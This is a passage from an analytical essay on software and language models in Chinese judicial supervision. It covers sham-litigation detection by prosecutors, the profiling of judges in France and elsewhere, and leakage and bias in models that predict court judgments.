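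Grading the quality of the reasoning is the most tempting use and the least reliable. Huang and colleagues also had a language model grade the appeal reasoning that the 20 models wrote, apparently out of ten. Seventeen models scored between 7.0 and 8.0, including one at 7.2 that was among the worst at predicting reversals. Writing reasoning and predicting reversals are different tasks, but a grader that hardly separates strong models from weak ones is probably rewarding fluent legal prose.

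*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reached a similar conclusion by testing models on Poland's qualifying exam for the National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. No model passed the written judgment. GPT-4.1 got 37 points out of 100, and Bielik, a Polish model, got 8. On average, the models were right on 72% of the facts but less than 40% of the legal reasoning. They were reliable at checking procedural elements and finding missing formal requirements, which are also the checks that rules settle best. Models have improved greatly since then, so the exam result may be out of date. The warning that good prose can hide a serious mistake probably still holds, because better models also write better prose.

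A fair test of a grader needs reasons that experts have already assessed. *Vichara* (2026), which predicts and explains the results of Indian appeals, uses a test set of 3,044 appeals with expert-written explanations, so researchers can check its reasons as well as its predictions. Chinese courts could build something similar from retrials, in which a higher court explains what the earlier judgment got wrong.

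Anyone who uses a model to grade judgments has to decide what counts as an error. In *Judge AI*, GPT-4o decided a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided earlier. How sympathetic the defendant seemed influenced the judges but not the model. A model that ignores sympathy would mark the judges' leniency as a mistake, which is correct if the law leaves no room for sympathy. Sentencing law often does leave room for it, for example when a judge weighs an offender's remorse.

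Shanghai's planned drafting software will check its own first drafts for logic and correct use of law. That may catch slips, but a model that misread the case file when drafting may make the same mistake when checking. Checking the draft with a second model or a fixed rule gives the judge more independent evidence.

### Central checks and the independence of judges

Central checks are most valuable in cases that nobody will appeal, which include most first-instance cases. Court presidents and division heads already read cases equal in number to 39% of those closed in 2025. Software could check dates and sums, leaving these reviewers more time for the reasoning. Warning a judge before signing is also less intrusive than the old approval system, since the judge still decides.

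The strongest objection concerns the consistency alerts. If an alert goes to a superior who can open an inquiry, it partly restores the approval system, with software selecting the cases. A judge who has to explain every unusual fine will impose fewer of them, including justified ones, which will make the usual range look even more settled. China's constitution grants independence to the courts, not to individual judges, so supervision inside a court is not formally interference. The Council of Europe's 2010 recommendation on judges, by contrast, protects each judge from pressure within the judiciary as well as outside it.

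Who receives an alert should depend on the kind of check. A missing order or an unlawful panel justifies a forced alert, which a colleague can safely see because a rule settles whether there is an error. A deviation alert should go only to the judge, with the comparison group attached, and should not affect the judge's evaluation. A corrupt judge may ignore a private warning, but a single unusual sentence is weak evidence of corruption. Court managers can look for patterns across a judge's cases, as in the probation example, and prosecutors can review suspicious judgments from outside the court.

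## Supervising courts and litigants through their judgments

A judge normally sees one dispute at a time and hears only the people who come to court. Prosecutors can compare judgments from many courts, look up the parties in company, bank and pension records, and question people who never attended a hearing. In China they use these powers heavily against sham litigation. Software flags judgments for prosecutors to examine, and they must then find out what happened.

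### Signs of a sham loan suit

A prosecutor starts by choosing a type of abuse narrow enough to have recognisable signs. Lending is an obvious choice. According to 滕 and 贾 (2022), procuratorates took on 267,000 requests and other cases for the review of final civil judgments from 2019 to June 2022, and 80,000 of these concerned loans. Prosecutors protested or recommended a retrial in about a third of the loan cases (27,000), compared with about 11% of the others.

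In some sham loan suits the two sides work together. For example, a debtor who is about to lose his house to a bank gets a friend to sue him for an invented loan, admits the debt, and lets the friend claim a share of the sale proceeds. In others the borrower is the victim, for instance because the note covers a gambling debt or interest that the lender deducted in advance. Both kinds tend to produce an uncontested claim, since the colluding borrower does not want to defend the suit and the victim may be too frightened to.

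The next step is to write down the signs, together with the records that could confirm or dispel the suspicion.

| Sign in the judgments | Possible innocent explanation | Records to check |
|---|---|---|
| One plaintiff in many loan suits | A licensed lender | Licences, courts' lists of frequent lenders |
| The same lawyer or firm on both sides of linked suits | A small town with few lawyers | Who paid the fees |
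| The defendant admits everything or stays away | The debt is real | Other creditors, property about to be sold |
| Notes with the same wording or close dates | A printed form from a shop | Bank transfers, the lender's means |
| Both sides share an address or an owner | A family or a group of companies | Company and household registers |

China Services Info's *Prosecutors handle 5,500 civil fraud cases in 2 years* describes a 2017 case from Wuhan in which the last sign would have helped. One man owned both companies in a suit over a house sale, which he had invented to move assets out of his creditors' reach. Two judges, accused of taking bribes, settled the case quickly. A corrupt judge's judgments may not reveal that the parties share an owner, but the company register lists the owner.

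No single sign is enough, and each is easy to avoid. If a program flags anyone with more than ten loan suits in one court, it will miss a lender who files forty suits by bringing eight in each of five courts. Courts can help by sharing lists. Caixin Global's *How to Find Illegal Lenders* (2019) describes a court that listed people who filed many lending suits and shared the list with prosecutors, police and financial regulators, but not the public. If an investigation confirmed that a listed lender had no licence, the borrowers would owe only the principal and a basic rate of interest.

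Prosecutors in Shaoxing, a city in Zhejiang province, were among the first to build software that searches civil judgments for such signs. In early 2020, prosecutors in Xiangshan, a county in the same province, used a "civil judgment smart supervision system" described in 浙江法治报 (2022), a Zhejiang legal newspaper. They compared a list of people linked to predatory lending with the court's list of professional lenders, and looked for unusual judgments. One plaintiff, a lawyer, kept appearing. He had brought more than 200 private loan suits between 2018 and 2020, and the number rose steeply each year.

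Courts had already dismissed some of these suits because he had not really bought the debts he was suing on. The prosecutors suspected the same defect in the others and opened reviews of eight judgments in May 2020. They questioned borrowers and other witnesses and obtained their bank records. They also found a clause in the transfer agreement that let either side recover its losses if the other cancelled, including what the lawyer had spent on the case. This clause looks more like part of an arrangement for running a lawsuit than part of a debt sale.

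Comparing loan notes across lawsuits can also expose gambling loans of the kind Mr Zhou alleges in Ms Chen's invented case. In Xin County, Henan, the owner of a car-rental shop sued three men for more than 1.2 million yuan in total and won, because the court treated their signed notes as proof of genuine loans. Each note looked ordinary by itself, but 检察日报 (2022), the prosecutors' national newspaper, reports that prosecutors noticed patterns when they read all his loan files together. The three men had borrowed over the same period, often only days apart, in sums between 10,000 and 50,000 yuan that were never round numbers. The later notes were on a standard form, and the lender seemed to have too little money to lend so much. The first lead was a referral from a higher procuratorate, and these patterns showed the prosecutors what to investigate.

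### From a lead to a retrial

The best-documented example of the whole process concerns pensions. In winter 2023 a data model at the procuratorate of Wenfeng, a district of Anyang in Henan, flagged a department store that 66 people had successfully sued within two years for recognition as employees. A labour arbitration commission had granted another 61 people the same recognition. All 127 were close to retirement, and recognition of past employment could help them obtain pensions. The Supreme People's Procuratorate's newspaper reports that the claims, start dates and wages were nearly identical, and that the company disputed nothing at the hearings.

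The prosecutors then checked the story by hand. The claimants said they had worked since the 1990s at an umbrella factory that later became the store. The factory had covered 45 square metres and never employed more than seven people. People who had supposedly worked together for years didn't know one another. A seal made in February 2015 appeared on a payroll dated 1995, and the agencies named on official documents about the factory's reorganisation denied issuing them. The organiser, who had charged each claimant 15,000 yuan, confessed.

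On 20 May 2024 the procuratorate sent a recommendation to the arbitration commission, which cancelled its 61 awards four days later. Retrials corrected the 66 judgments between September and December, and a court later sentenced the organiser. The procuratorate puts the pension money saved at more than 66 million yuan.

Before the retrials, a consistency check on these judgments would have found nothing wrong. Because the claimants had won all 66 suits, it would have flagged a judge who rejected a 67th claim. The Wenfeng model worked because it flagged the uniform outcomes as suspicious and compared the rulings with company and social insurance records.

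Most of the 12 signs in the Wenfeng model would not help detect other frauds, so prosecutors have to build a new model for each type. In Suzhou they began with a small hotel that had lost a copyright suit for putting projectors in its rooms. The plaintiff's authorisation from the film's producer was forged. Prosecutors also tested the equipment and concluded that the hotel had supplied only a projector and an internet connection, not films. The intermediate court ordered a retrial after a protest. The prosecutors then found more than 200 similar suits in Suzhou since 2023 and built a model that compares plaintiffs, sources of rights, methods of collecting evidence and numbers of suits. According to the Supreme People's Procuratorate's newspaper, the model produced over 70 leads from more than ten provinces, and Suzhou's procuratorates took up 14 cases.

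Checking by hand also protects people whom a model wrongly flags. In Zaoyang, Hubei, prosecutors matched records of welfare payments with a list of people sentenced to prison, and got three names. Two of the three had applied lawfully after their release. The third had received payments during 14 months in prison.

A search for repeat plaintiffs would probably miss a fraud carried out through a single lawsuit. In Wuxi, a building company sued a tourism company for more than 98 million yuan in construction fees, a month after a court had put the tourism company's land and unfinished buildings up for auction. The court had valued the buildings at about the same sum. The building company asked to be paid ahead of other creditors, and the tourism company did not object. 卢 and 郭 (2022) report that prosecutors learned of the case from a letter sent by a member of the public in 2019. Starting with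 24 payment slips, the prosecutors traced the money through bank records and protested against the judgment, and a state-owned bank recovered mortgage rights worth over 67 million yuan. A model could look for uncontested claims filed soon after an auction notice, but only if somebody had thought of that sign beforehand.

Stopping a sham suit before judgment does less harm than overturning a false judgment at a retrial, because it spares the defendant years under that judgment. One judge grew suspicious of a plaintiff who had 32 loan suits in the same court and a record of running a gambling den. The borrowers would explain themselves only by telephone. 浙江法治报 (2021) reports that the judge referred the matter to the police, who uncovered a criminal gang. The judge later joined the court of Jindong district in Jinhua, Zhejiang, which also uses software to look for sham suits. In one case the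 software flagged three doubtful points in the claim, and the plaintiff asked to withdraw, according to 许 and 胡 (2022).

### Comparing the police opinion, the indictment and the judgment

In criminal cases, prosecutors already hold most of the documents they need. Shanghai's prosecutors plan to use them, according to a 2026 specification, 上海政府采购网's *检察法律监督通用认知基础语言模型子系统（2026年升级改造）建设项目采购需求*. The specification requires a contractor to extend a language-model system from three offences (dangerous driving, intentional injury and theft) to twelve by 31 July 2027. The new offences are fraud, drug crimes, picking quarrels, helping online crime, concealing criminal proceeds, causing a traffic accident, damaging property, illegal business operations and offences connected with prostitution.

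The contractor has to process more than 20 million pages of old case files. For each file, software must sort the documents, read scanned pages and extract elements such as names, times and acts. There are 773,000 files on dangerous driving alone, with 528 elements to extract. Most of the system is meant to help prosecutors review evidence, prepare interrogations and draft documents. It will also look for police violations, such as interrogation records so alike that someone probably copied them.

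A function called "review of the judgment result" compares the police opinion recommending prosecution, the indictment and the judgment. It extracts the same elements from each, shows them in a table, marks the differences and links every entry to its source. Prosecutors can change the comparison rules. In an invented theft case from 2025, the table might look like this:

| Element | Police opinion | Indictment | Judgment |
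|---|---|---|---|
| Number of thefts | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Value (yuan) | 14,000 | 11,000 | 11,000 |
| Last release from prison | March 2022 | March 2022 | not mentioned |
| Repeat offender | yes | yes | no |

The first two differences are probably harmless, because a prosecutor may drop a theft that the evidence doesn't support. The last two suggest that the court overlooked an earlier prison term and so missed the heavier sentence that the law requires. Prosecutors have only ten days to protest against a first-instance criminal judgment, so a table that appears on the day the judgment arrives is much more useful than a review a month later.

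The comparison can't find an error that all three documents share. In the case of Che, whose murder conviction stood for 21 years, the police, the prosecutors and the court all accepted the same false account, so the table would probably have shown no important difference. The comparison also makes the indictment look like the standard from which the court has departed. Prosecutors are both a party to the criminal case and its supervisors, and a judge who rejects one of their charges for lack of proof may be doing what the law requires. The tool would be fairer if it also prompted prosecutors to review indictments that courts had rejected.

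The system's reading errors will also create false differences. The specification sets a 90% accuracy target for its agents' answers but none for this comparison. If the system read each value correctly 90% of the time and its errors were independent, all three values for an element would be right in only 73% of cases. The links to the source will let prosecutors catch most of these errors quickly, though checking a fifty-row table will take time.

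Two entries in the specification seem to contain text pasted from another list. The entry for anti-drug publicity describes a test of how police collect testimony, and the entry for searching drug cases describes a check on excessive detention. The contractor will have to ask what these functions are supposed to do.

### What the 2025 figures count

Procuratorates nationwide handled about 268,000 civil cases in 2025 and issued about 105,000 supervisory opinions, according to GMT8 Press's *In 2025, the procuratorate put forward correction opinions on 54,500 cases* (2026). Only a tenth of the opinions challenged a final judgment.

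| Subject of the opinion | Number in 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Final civil judgments | 10,555 | 90.7% of completed cases ended in a changed judgment, remand or settlement |
| Conduct of civil trials | 39,779 | Courts accepted 97.4% |
| Enforcement of civil judgments | about 54,500 | Courts accepted 96.1% |

The Supreme People's Procuratorate also reports that prosecutors had 5,728 sham suits corrected and charged 734 people with sham litigation. In criminal cases, courts decided 4,713 protests and changed the judgment or ordered a new trial in 71.1% of them. Supervision turned 79 convictions into acquittals and 51 acquittals into convictions. In administrative cases, prosecutors protested or recommended a retrial only 646 times.

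These figures count all supervision, whether a case came from a party's application, a letter from the public, a prosecutor's own reading or a program, so they don't measure what software added. The Procuratorate separately counts leads and cases from its data models, but that count covers every field of its work, including environmental and consumer cases, and doesn't show how many of the cases prosecutors would have found anyway.

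The high acceptance rates partly reflect the kind of fault that prosecutors raise. A model from Lujiang, a county in Anhui, searches judgments on the courts' public website for missed deadlines in administrative cases. It found that a court had received a government agency's defence on 8 June 2020 and sent it to the plaintiffs on 23 June, although the law allows five days. Prosecutors opened a case in March 2025, and the court accepted their recommendation. The court had little reason to refuse, since the dates proved the delay and the original result did not change. More than 700 procuratorates now use the model. It can check only published judgments, so a court that withholds more of them will attract fewer complaints.

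Trends are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Yang's *Prosecutors handle 5,500 civil fraud cases in 2 years* (2019) reported 5,455 sham-suit cases from 2017 to March 2019, or roughly 2,400 a year, less than half the 2025 figure. The increase could come from more fraud or from more searching for it. In the first half of 2026 prosecutors handled 3,186 cases, 18.6% fewer than a year earlier. China Daily's *New forms of false litigation a big concern* (2026) treats the drop as a sign that enforcement has curbed the practice to some extent, but it also reports new forms of abuse, which older models may not detect.

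The Supreme People's Procuratorate could measure how much software contributes quite easily, because it shares models between offices through a national platform. It could give a new model to a randomly chosen half of the procuratorates for a year, then compare how many judgments courts corrected in each half. Corrected judgments would be a better measure than leads, since a model can produce thousands of leads without any being right.

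### Models built to produce leads

Chinese scholars have criticised the gap between leads and results for several years. Dong and Zhang (2023), in *大数据法律监督的发展隐忧及优化路径*, find that data matching produces far more leads than prove valid. They blame incomplete lists of signs, which make prosecutors spend a lot of time and labour ruling out useless leads. They add that some offices had spent heavily for little effect, and others had merely put a fashionable label on their work.

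Offices report very different shares of leads that become cases, which makes the shares hard to compare.

| Model or office | Leads | Cases opened |
|---|---|---|
| All models nationally, 2025 | 350,200 | 169,000 (48%) |
| Beijing's Fourth Branch, 20 models, 2023 | 409 | 369 (90%) |
| Suzhou copyright model | over 70 | 14 (about 20%) |

田 (2024), who heads the Beijing office, presents its figures as evidence of success. A high share may mean that a model is precise, that staff count a lead only after checking it, or that they open cases over trivial faults. Opening a case doesn't establish that anyone did wrong. The Wenfeng office reports that its pension model led to 140 changed judgments and 113 cancelled awards from 272 cases, which is much stronger evidence. But it also passed more than 9,000 other leads to procuratorates elsewhere, and the outcomes of those leads would test the model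 more fairly than the cases its builders chose to pursue.

Rewards for building models add to the problem. Prosecutors hold national competitions for them, and the Lujiang model received a nomination in the 2025 contest. The procuratorate in Sujiatun, a district of Shenyang, describes an atmosphere in which everyone competes to be a model builder. One of its models, on slaughterhouses that tamper with pollution monitors, produced nine leads and three cases. A small yield can be worth the effort when the harm is serious, but building a separate model for every narrow problem takes time that staff could spend on investigation. In October 2024 the Supreme People's Procuratorate stopped ranking local offices by their case data and abolished its set of performance indicators, which should weaken the incentive. Its annual report still lists the numbers of models and leads.

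Data quality is the other common complaint. Dong and Zhang describe records scattered across separate systems, local databases with differing contents, and large stores of unused information. An office that builds a model on its own city's data will miss a lender who sues in the next city. Settlements are a particular gap because courts need not publish most of them. Yet *虚假调解的审查判断与检察监督* (2024) treats sham settlements, in which colluding parties ask the court to confirm an agreement, as a prominent problem. It reports that prosecutors struggle to get evidence and to draw the line between fraud and the parties' freedom to settle. *民事虚假诉讼检察监督研究* (2024) concludes that supervision of sham suits has not yet performed its intended role.

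More data would help prosecutors, but it would also show them information about many people whom nobody suspects. Dong and Zhang set out three positions on how far prosecutors may go: their own files only, data from the police, courts and other justice agencies, or any data at all. Practitioners tend to favour the last. Dong and Zhang would limit access to data relevant to legal supervision, and share it only where the benefit justifies the intrusion. These limits seem right for a search that covers everybody's bank transfers or medical records. The case for them is weaker for company registers and court deadlines, which reveal little about private life.

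They also criticise some offices for concentrating on small defects in documents and slow data entry, and urge them to turn to problems that affect people's lives. Software makes it tempting to pursue small defects because dates are easy to compare. A model that searched 340,000 online court auctions in Zhejiang found 3,636 procedural leads, according to 浙江法治报 (2022). Some procedural faults, such as a missing notice, may hide a rigged sale, but prosecutors have to look for the rigging as well as the fault.

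### Comparing judges from outside

Lawyers, journalists and researchers can also use judgments to supervise courts, provided that the texts name the judges. In 2016 the French tax lawyer and programmer Michaël Benesty published figures showing wide differences in how often individual presiding judges rejected appeals against deportation orders. France then made such comparisons a crime. Article 33 of its justice reform act of March 2019 forbids reusing the names of judges or court clerks with the purpose or effect of evaluating, analysing, comparing or predicting how they work. Offenders risk up to five years in prison and a fine of 300,000 euros, but comparing whole courts remains legal.

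France's Constitutional Council upheld the ban on profiling judges on 21 March 2019. It accepted that profiling could expose judges to pressure and encourage litigants to choose courts strategically, which would harm the justice system. Profiles may also be statistically misleading. French appeals usually go to panels that deliberate in secret and publish no dissents, so a presiding judge's figures may reflect the votes of two colleagues.

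Comparing judges on small numbers of cases is also misleading. Suppose 30 judges each decide 40 similar appeals, and each judge has a 40% chance of allowing any given appeal. Each would allow 16 on average, but about one of the 30 would allow ten or fewer by luck alone. A newspaper would be wrong to publish that judge's rate of 25% or less as evidence of harshness. The comparison is even less reliable if some judges receive harder cases.

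One argument against the ban is that differences between judges are sometimes far too large to be due to chance. Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag showed this for US asylum claims in *Refugee Roulette* (2007). In Miami's immigration court, a Colombian applicant had an 88% chance of success before one judge and a 5% chance before another. Applicants deserve to know about such differences, which a comparison of whole courts would have hidden. Malcolm Langford and Mikael Rask Madsen argued in *France Criminalises Research on Judges* (2019) that the French law threatens ordinary academic work. The law also favours large law firms and insurers over people who go to court once, because the firms' and insurers' lawyers know from long experience how particular judges tend to decide.

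The United States and Canada allow such analysis. Lex Machina, an American company, sells lawyers statistics on how individual judges rule and how long they take. A research centre at Syracuse University publishes the asylum denial rates of named immigration judges, and the Canadian law professor Sean Rehaag does similar work on refugee decisions. In 2016 the *Sarasota Herald-Tribune*, a Florida newspaper, compared the sentences that named judges gave black and white defendants. Such figures can embarrass a judge unfairly, but others can check them and publish a correction.

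Strategic litigation is a real concern, but a ban on analysis is a poor remedy. In 2021 plaintiffs filed about a quarter of new US patent suits in Waco, Texas, where they were sure to get a particular judge, and they did not need software to identify him. In July 2022 the district's chief judge ordered that new patent suits in Waco be randomly assigned among 12 judges, which removed most of the advantage. Random assignment also makes comparisons between judges fairer.

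France could address the stronger objections with a narrower rule that allows comparisons only of judges who sit alone and receive cases at random. The rule could also require a minimum number of decisions and a published method, and leave threats against judges to the ordinary criminal law. It would exclude Benesty's figures on presiding judges unless he could separate their influence from that of their panels, but it would allow a study like the one in Miami.

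France protects judges from comparison by outsiders, whereas in China it is mainly officials who compare named judges. Court managers see deviation alerts, and the Supreme People's Court hopes its internal database will reveal lawyers who keep winning before the same judge. Outside researchers face download limits and missing judgments, and until the order of January 2026 some courts also blacked out judges' names. Chinese judges may therefore have to answer to their superiors for figures that no outsider can check.

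## Training decision-support models on past judgments

Training a model to predict outcomes treats each past outcome as the correct answer, whereas software designed to detect abuse can flag an outcome as suspicious, as the Wenfeng pension model did.

### The argument for learning from outcomes

Developers who train a decision-support model on past judgments assume that past outcomes are mostly right, that a judgment contains what the court knew when it decided, and that future cases will resemble past ones. If these assumptions hold, a model that can predict past outcomes from the judgment texts will usually be right about a new case. Nobody has to write rules, and the model can train on 100,000 loan judgments, more than any judge will handle.

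A model trained on past judgments can be more accurate than the judgments themselves. Suppose the law gives the lender 86,000 yuan in every suit with Ms Li's facts, and judges get one suit in ten wrong through unrelated mistakes. A model trained on thousands of these suits will still learn the correct amount, because the mistakes have no common pattern. When tested against other past judgments, it will score only 90%, because its answers will differ from the wrong judgments.

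Suppose that 70% of judges credit part-payments to principal first, as Li's court did. The model will learn to answer 80,000 and will score 70% on a test that treats past judgments as correct, while a program that follows the Civil Code will score 30%. A developer who chooses the higher score will get the model that repeats the judges' mistake, and adding more judgments of the same kind will not correct it.

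Nobody knows how many errors in Chinese judgments are isolated mistakes and how many are habits, because higher courts have not reviewed most judgments. A court could estimate this by asking experienced judges to re-decide a random sample of old cases from their files. Two hundred cases per type of dispute would easily reveal a habit as common as this one.

Some recent systems rely on past outcomes even when they grade reasoning. In *LegalReasoner*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on Hong Kong cases to reason in steps. A second model gives each step three scores, and the lowest becomes the step's final score. One of the three is the share of sampled continuations from that step that end in the court's actual decision. If the court was wrong, a sound step will tend to lead away from its decision and get a low score. The system agreed with the courts in 80% of cases,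 compared with 72% for the same base model with ordinary training. This improvement in predicting decisions makes the system more correct only where the courts were right.

### Facts written after the decision

Judges usually finish writing the facts of a case once they know how they will decide it, and they choose the facts that support the decision. If Ms Chen's judge finds for her, the judgment may describe only the note and the transfer. If the judge finds for Mr Zhou, it will also describe the card game, the messages and the money that came back the same night. A model trained on such judgments will learn to predict a win for the borrower when the text mentions the same-night return. But in a pending case, the return appears in the file whichever way the judge decides.

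This is the least visible form of label leakage. Leakage is more obvious when a passage that a program has filed under facts contains a phrase such as "the claim fails" or "the claimant failed to establish". A developer can delete those phrases but can't restore a fact that the judge left out.

The best-known early experiment on judgment prediction had to work with such texts. In *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues (2016) used 584 cases about torture, fair trials and private life. The court had found that the state violated the applicant's rights in half of them. The researchers counted short sequences of words, grouped related ones into topics, and trained a simple classifier to separate violations from the rest. It was right 79% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The facts section was the best predictor, which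 they saw as support for legal realism, the theory that judges respond mainly to the facts of a case and less to legal rules.

The court had written that section. Aletras and colleagues admitted that its wording might be tailored to the outcome, but thought the effect was limited, because the court mostly takes its facts from national courts and the parties rarely dispute them. They had no access to applications or briefs, so they used judgments as a stand-in.

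Five years later, Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues tested whether the facts in a final judgment can stand in for those available before the decision, in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*. The European Court of Human Rights sends some applications to the government concerned, with a summary of the facts and the Court's questions, often years before it decides. The researchers trained the same kinds of model twice on the same cases, once with the facts from the final judgment and once with the earlier document sent to the government. They always tested the models on cases from a later year than the training cases. The results are F1 scores, averaged over violations and non-violations.

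| Year of the test cases | Neural model, facts from judgment | Neural model, earlier document | Word sequences, facts from judgment | Word sequences, earlier document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 2017 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| 2018 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| 2019 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| 2020 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

In four of the five years, using the facts from the judgment made the outcome look much easier to predict than it was. Leakage of the decision into those facts is probably not the whole explanation, because the earlier documents give only the applicant's side and so also leave out the government's answer, which a model could legitimately use. Text length doesn't explain the gap, since cutting the judgments' facts to the length of the earlier documents hardly changed the word-sequence model's results. The neural model clearly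 outperformed the word-sequence model on the judgments but not on the earlier documents, so its advantage may have come mostly from picking up traces of the decision.

Masha Medvedeva and Pauline McBride surveyed more than 150 papers on judgment prediction in 2023 and concluded that only about 7% actually predicted court decisions. Most of the others used texts written after the outcome was known. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) makes the same criticism and adds that a court's decision may depend on context missing from the documents and on how a particular judge reads the arguments.

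### Leakage in the language-model era

The most detailed measurement of leakage so far uses claims from the UK's Employment Tribunal. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) collected 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments. Each model predicted a win, a loss or some other result from a short description of the claim and a summary of the facts. A language model wrote the summaries and was instructed to leave out the outcome, but at least one of two experts still found signs of it in 289 of the 1,128 test claims.

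The best models reached an average F1 of 0.62. Law PhD students specialising in employment law reached about 0.51 from the same texts, and the language model DeepSeek scored 0.47 to 0.54 without special training. To find out what the models were using, DeepSeek was asked which of the 5,000 most common three-word phrases revealed the outcome. It picked 200, such as "claimant failed to", and a model that used only these phrases scored 0.56, better than the students.

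Watson and colleagues then removed the 200 phrases. Removing them from the test cases lowered the score of a model trained on the full text from 0.623 to 0.609, while a model trained without them scored 0.616. The researchers conclude that judgments are usable for prediction if developers first audit them for leakage.

That conclusion is too optimistic. Deleting 200 phrases doesn't undo the judge's choice of facts, and the remaining 4,800 may carry the same information in weaker form. The list of phrases is also unreliable. A law professor checked a sample of 30 and agreed with DeepSeek on only 53%. One listed phrase, "unauthorised deduction from", is part of the ordinary name of a claim for unpaid wages, which a worker would use on the first form. So the audit probably removed some legitimate information and left some leakage in place. *The CLC-UKET Dataset* (2024), an older test built from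 the same tribunal's decisions, used extracted facts because too few original claims were available, and reports that this may have biased the input.

Liu, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Legal Fact Prediction*, tried to predict judgments from information closer to what a litigant knows before trial. From 657 Chinese civil judgments they extracted the plaintiff's claims, the evidence each side submitted, and the facts the court found. Language models then predicted whether the court would grant each claim fully, partly or not at all. GPT-4o was right on 56% of the claims when it had the court's facts and on 51% when it had only the claims and the evidence. When the defendant had submitted no evidence, the figures were 62% and 50%. In those cases the court's account of the facts may be the only sign that it doubted the plaintiff's story.

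Asking a model to work out the likely facts first and then the result closed about 38% of the five-point gap on average. However, the models tended to accept the plaintiff's account. They got 66% of claims right when the plaintiff won completely, 23% when the plaintiff lost completely, and 12% when the plaintiff lost even though the defendant had submitted nothing. A tool with that tendency would be dangerous in loan suits, where many borrowers never appear. Newer models would presumably do better. The true gap is probably wider than the five points measured, because the lists of evidence also came from the judgments, where the court had already summarised what each item was supposed to prove.

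Developers can also add leakage while trying to clean their data. For *LegalReasoner*, Shi and colleagues had GPT-4 expand each description of the facts, using the court's reasoning and judgment, so that it was full enough to support the decision. GPT-4 and legal experts then checked that nothing revealed the result. This check can catch a sentence that gives away who won, but GPT-4 still selected the added facts for their relevance to a known result.

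Courts could avoid most of this problem because they hold the documents that researchers lack. A court could train and test a model on the complaint, the defence and the evidence as they stood before the hearing, and use the judgment only for the label. This would take much more work than downloading judgments, and the scores would be lower, but they would measure performance on the task that a judge or litigant faces.

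### Disputes that never reach a judgment

Even before courts decide which judgments to publish, a collection of judgments leaves out people who never sued, who settled, or whose complaints were rejected at the outset. In 2015 the European Court of Human Rights gave 891 judgments on the merits, while its judges declared inadmissible or struck out about 83,700 applications. Since the court doesn't publish most of those decisions, Aletras and colleagues could train their model only on applications that had passed the first stage. New applicants will most likely be rejected at that stage, and the training data contains no such rejections, so the model's 79% accuracy is of little use to them.

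Parties also choose which disputes to litigate. George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that people tend to settle when both sides can foresee the result, so the disputes that go to trial are unusually uncertain. Chinese loan suits often have the opposite bias, because lenders sue over clear debts and the borrowers don't come to court. A model trained on these suits learns mostly from easy wins for lenders and has few examples of a contested case like Chen's.

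The effect is most extreme in criminal cases. *The Cases LJP Never Sees* (Lu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that Chinese courts have acquitted fewer than one in a thousand defendants in public prosecutions every year since 2010. Prosecutors have already dropped the weak cases. Suppose that police send prosecutors 1,000 cases, prosecutors drop 200, and courts convict in 799 of the other 800. A model trained on the judgments could predict "guilty" every time and be right in 99.9% of its test cases. If police or prosecutors used it on the original 1,000 cases, it would also predict "guilty" for all 200 that prosecutors dropped.

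Lu and colleagues built a test from 4,630 published decisions by Chinese prosecutors. A model has to choose between prosecution and three grounds for dropping a case: the evidence is insufficient, the law excludes liability, or the offence is too minor to deserve punishment. They also gave the same models a standard test of naming the charge in cases that ended in conviction. Averaged over seven models, F1 was 0.71 on charges and 0.58 on the prosecutors' decisions, even though the charge test has more than 200 possible answers and the decision test has only four. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 0.84 on charges and 0.72 on decisions. For minor offences that prosecutors had chosen to drop, the average was only 0.39. Stronger models have come out since, and the two tests differ in more than the stage of the case. Still, how well a model named charges was clearly a poor guide to how well it decided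 whether a case should go to trial.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, by rewarding it for matching the prosecutor's answer, and varied how often each answer appeared in the training cases. When "insufficient evidence" was the answer in 55% of those cases, the model correctly identified 91% of the insufficient-evidence cases in the test, up from 24% before training. But only 8% of the cases it labeled "insufficient evidence" had that answer, down from 64%. Training had made the model give the common answer more often but had not taught it to distinguish weak evidence from strong.

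Models can also be poor at predicting which claims a court will reject. *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction* (2023) found that a leading model had an F1 of 75 out of 100 for accepted claims but only 10 for rejected ones, which was worse than random guessing. A single average over all outcomes would have hidden this weakness. A model designed to predict rejected claims better raised their F1 to 24.

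### Changes in the law

Prediction also fails when future cases stop resembling past ones. Under joint rules in force since 28 December 2023, Chinese authorities can treat drunk driving as too minor to punish if the driver's blood contains less than 150 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres and there are no aggravating circumstances. Before that, courts convicted many drivers with levels between 80 and 150. A model trained on judgments up to 2023 would still recommend convicting a driver with a level of 120. New judgments would correct the model only slowly, because most such drivers no longer reach court.

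*Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) studies a much larger break, Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. It divides Ukrainian court decisions into three periods, the last beginning with the invasion, which brought martial law, altered deadlines, new crimes such as collaboration with the enemy, and a surge in military cases. An earlier study of the same periods found that the performance of a model based on word frequencies fell by 27.9 percentage points, more than the difference between a good model and a poor one on most legal tests.

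Performance can also fall sharply without any obvious change in the law. In the European experiment, the neural model's score on judgments dropped from 0.92 for 2019 to 0.56 for 2020. Medvedeva and colleagues compared the two years' texts, countries and procedures but could not explain the drop. A court that had approved the model based on its 2019 results would have been using a nearly useless tool a year later.

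Most tests can't reveal this because they divide the cases at random, so a model may train on a 2022 judgment and then predict one from 2015. Shi and colleagues used cases from 1900 to 2023 and don't report dividing them by date. *The CLC-UKET Dataset* acknowledges that predicting outcomes without the decision date may cause errors. Testing a model on cases later than those it trained on is easy, and courts should require it.

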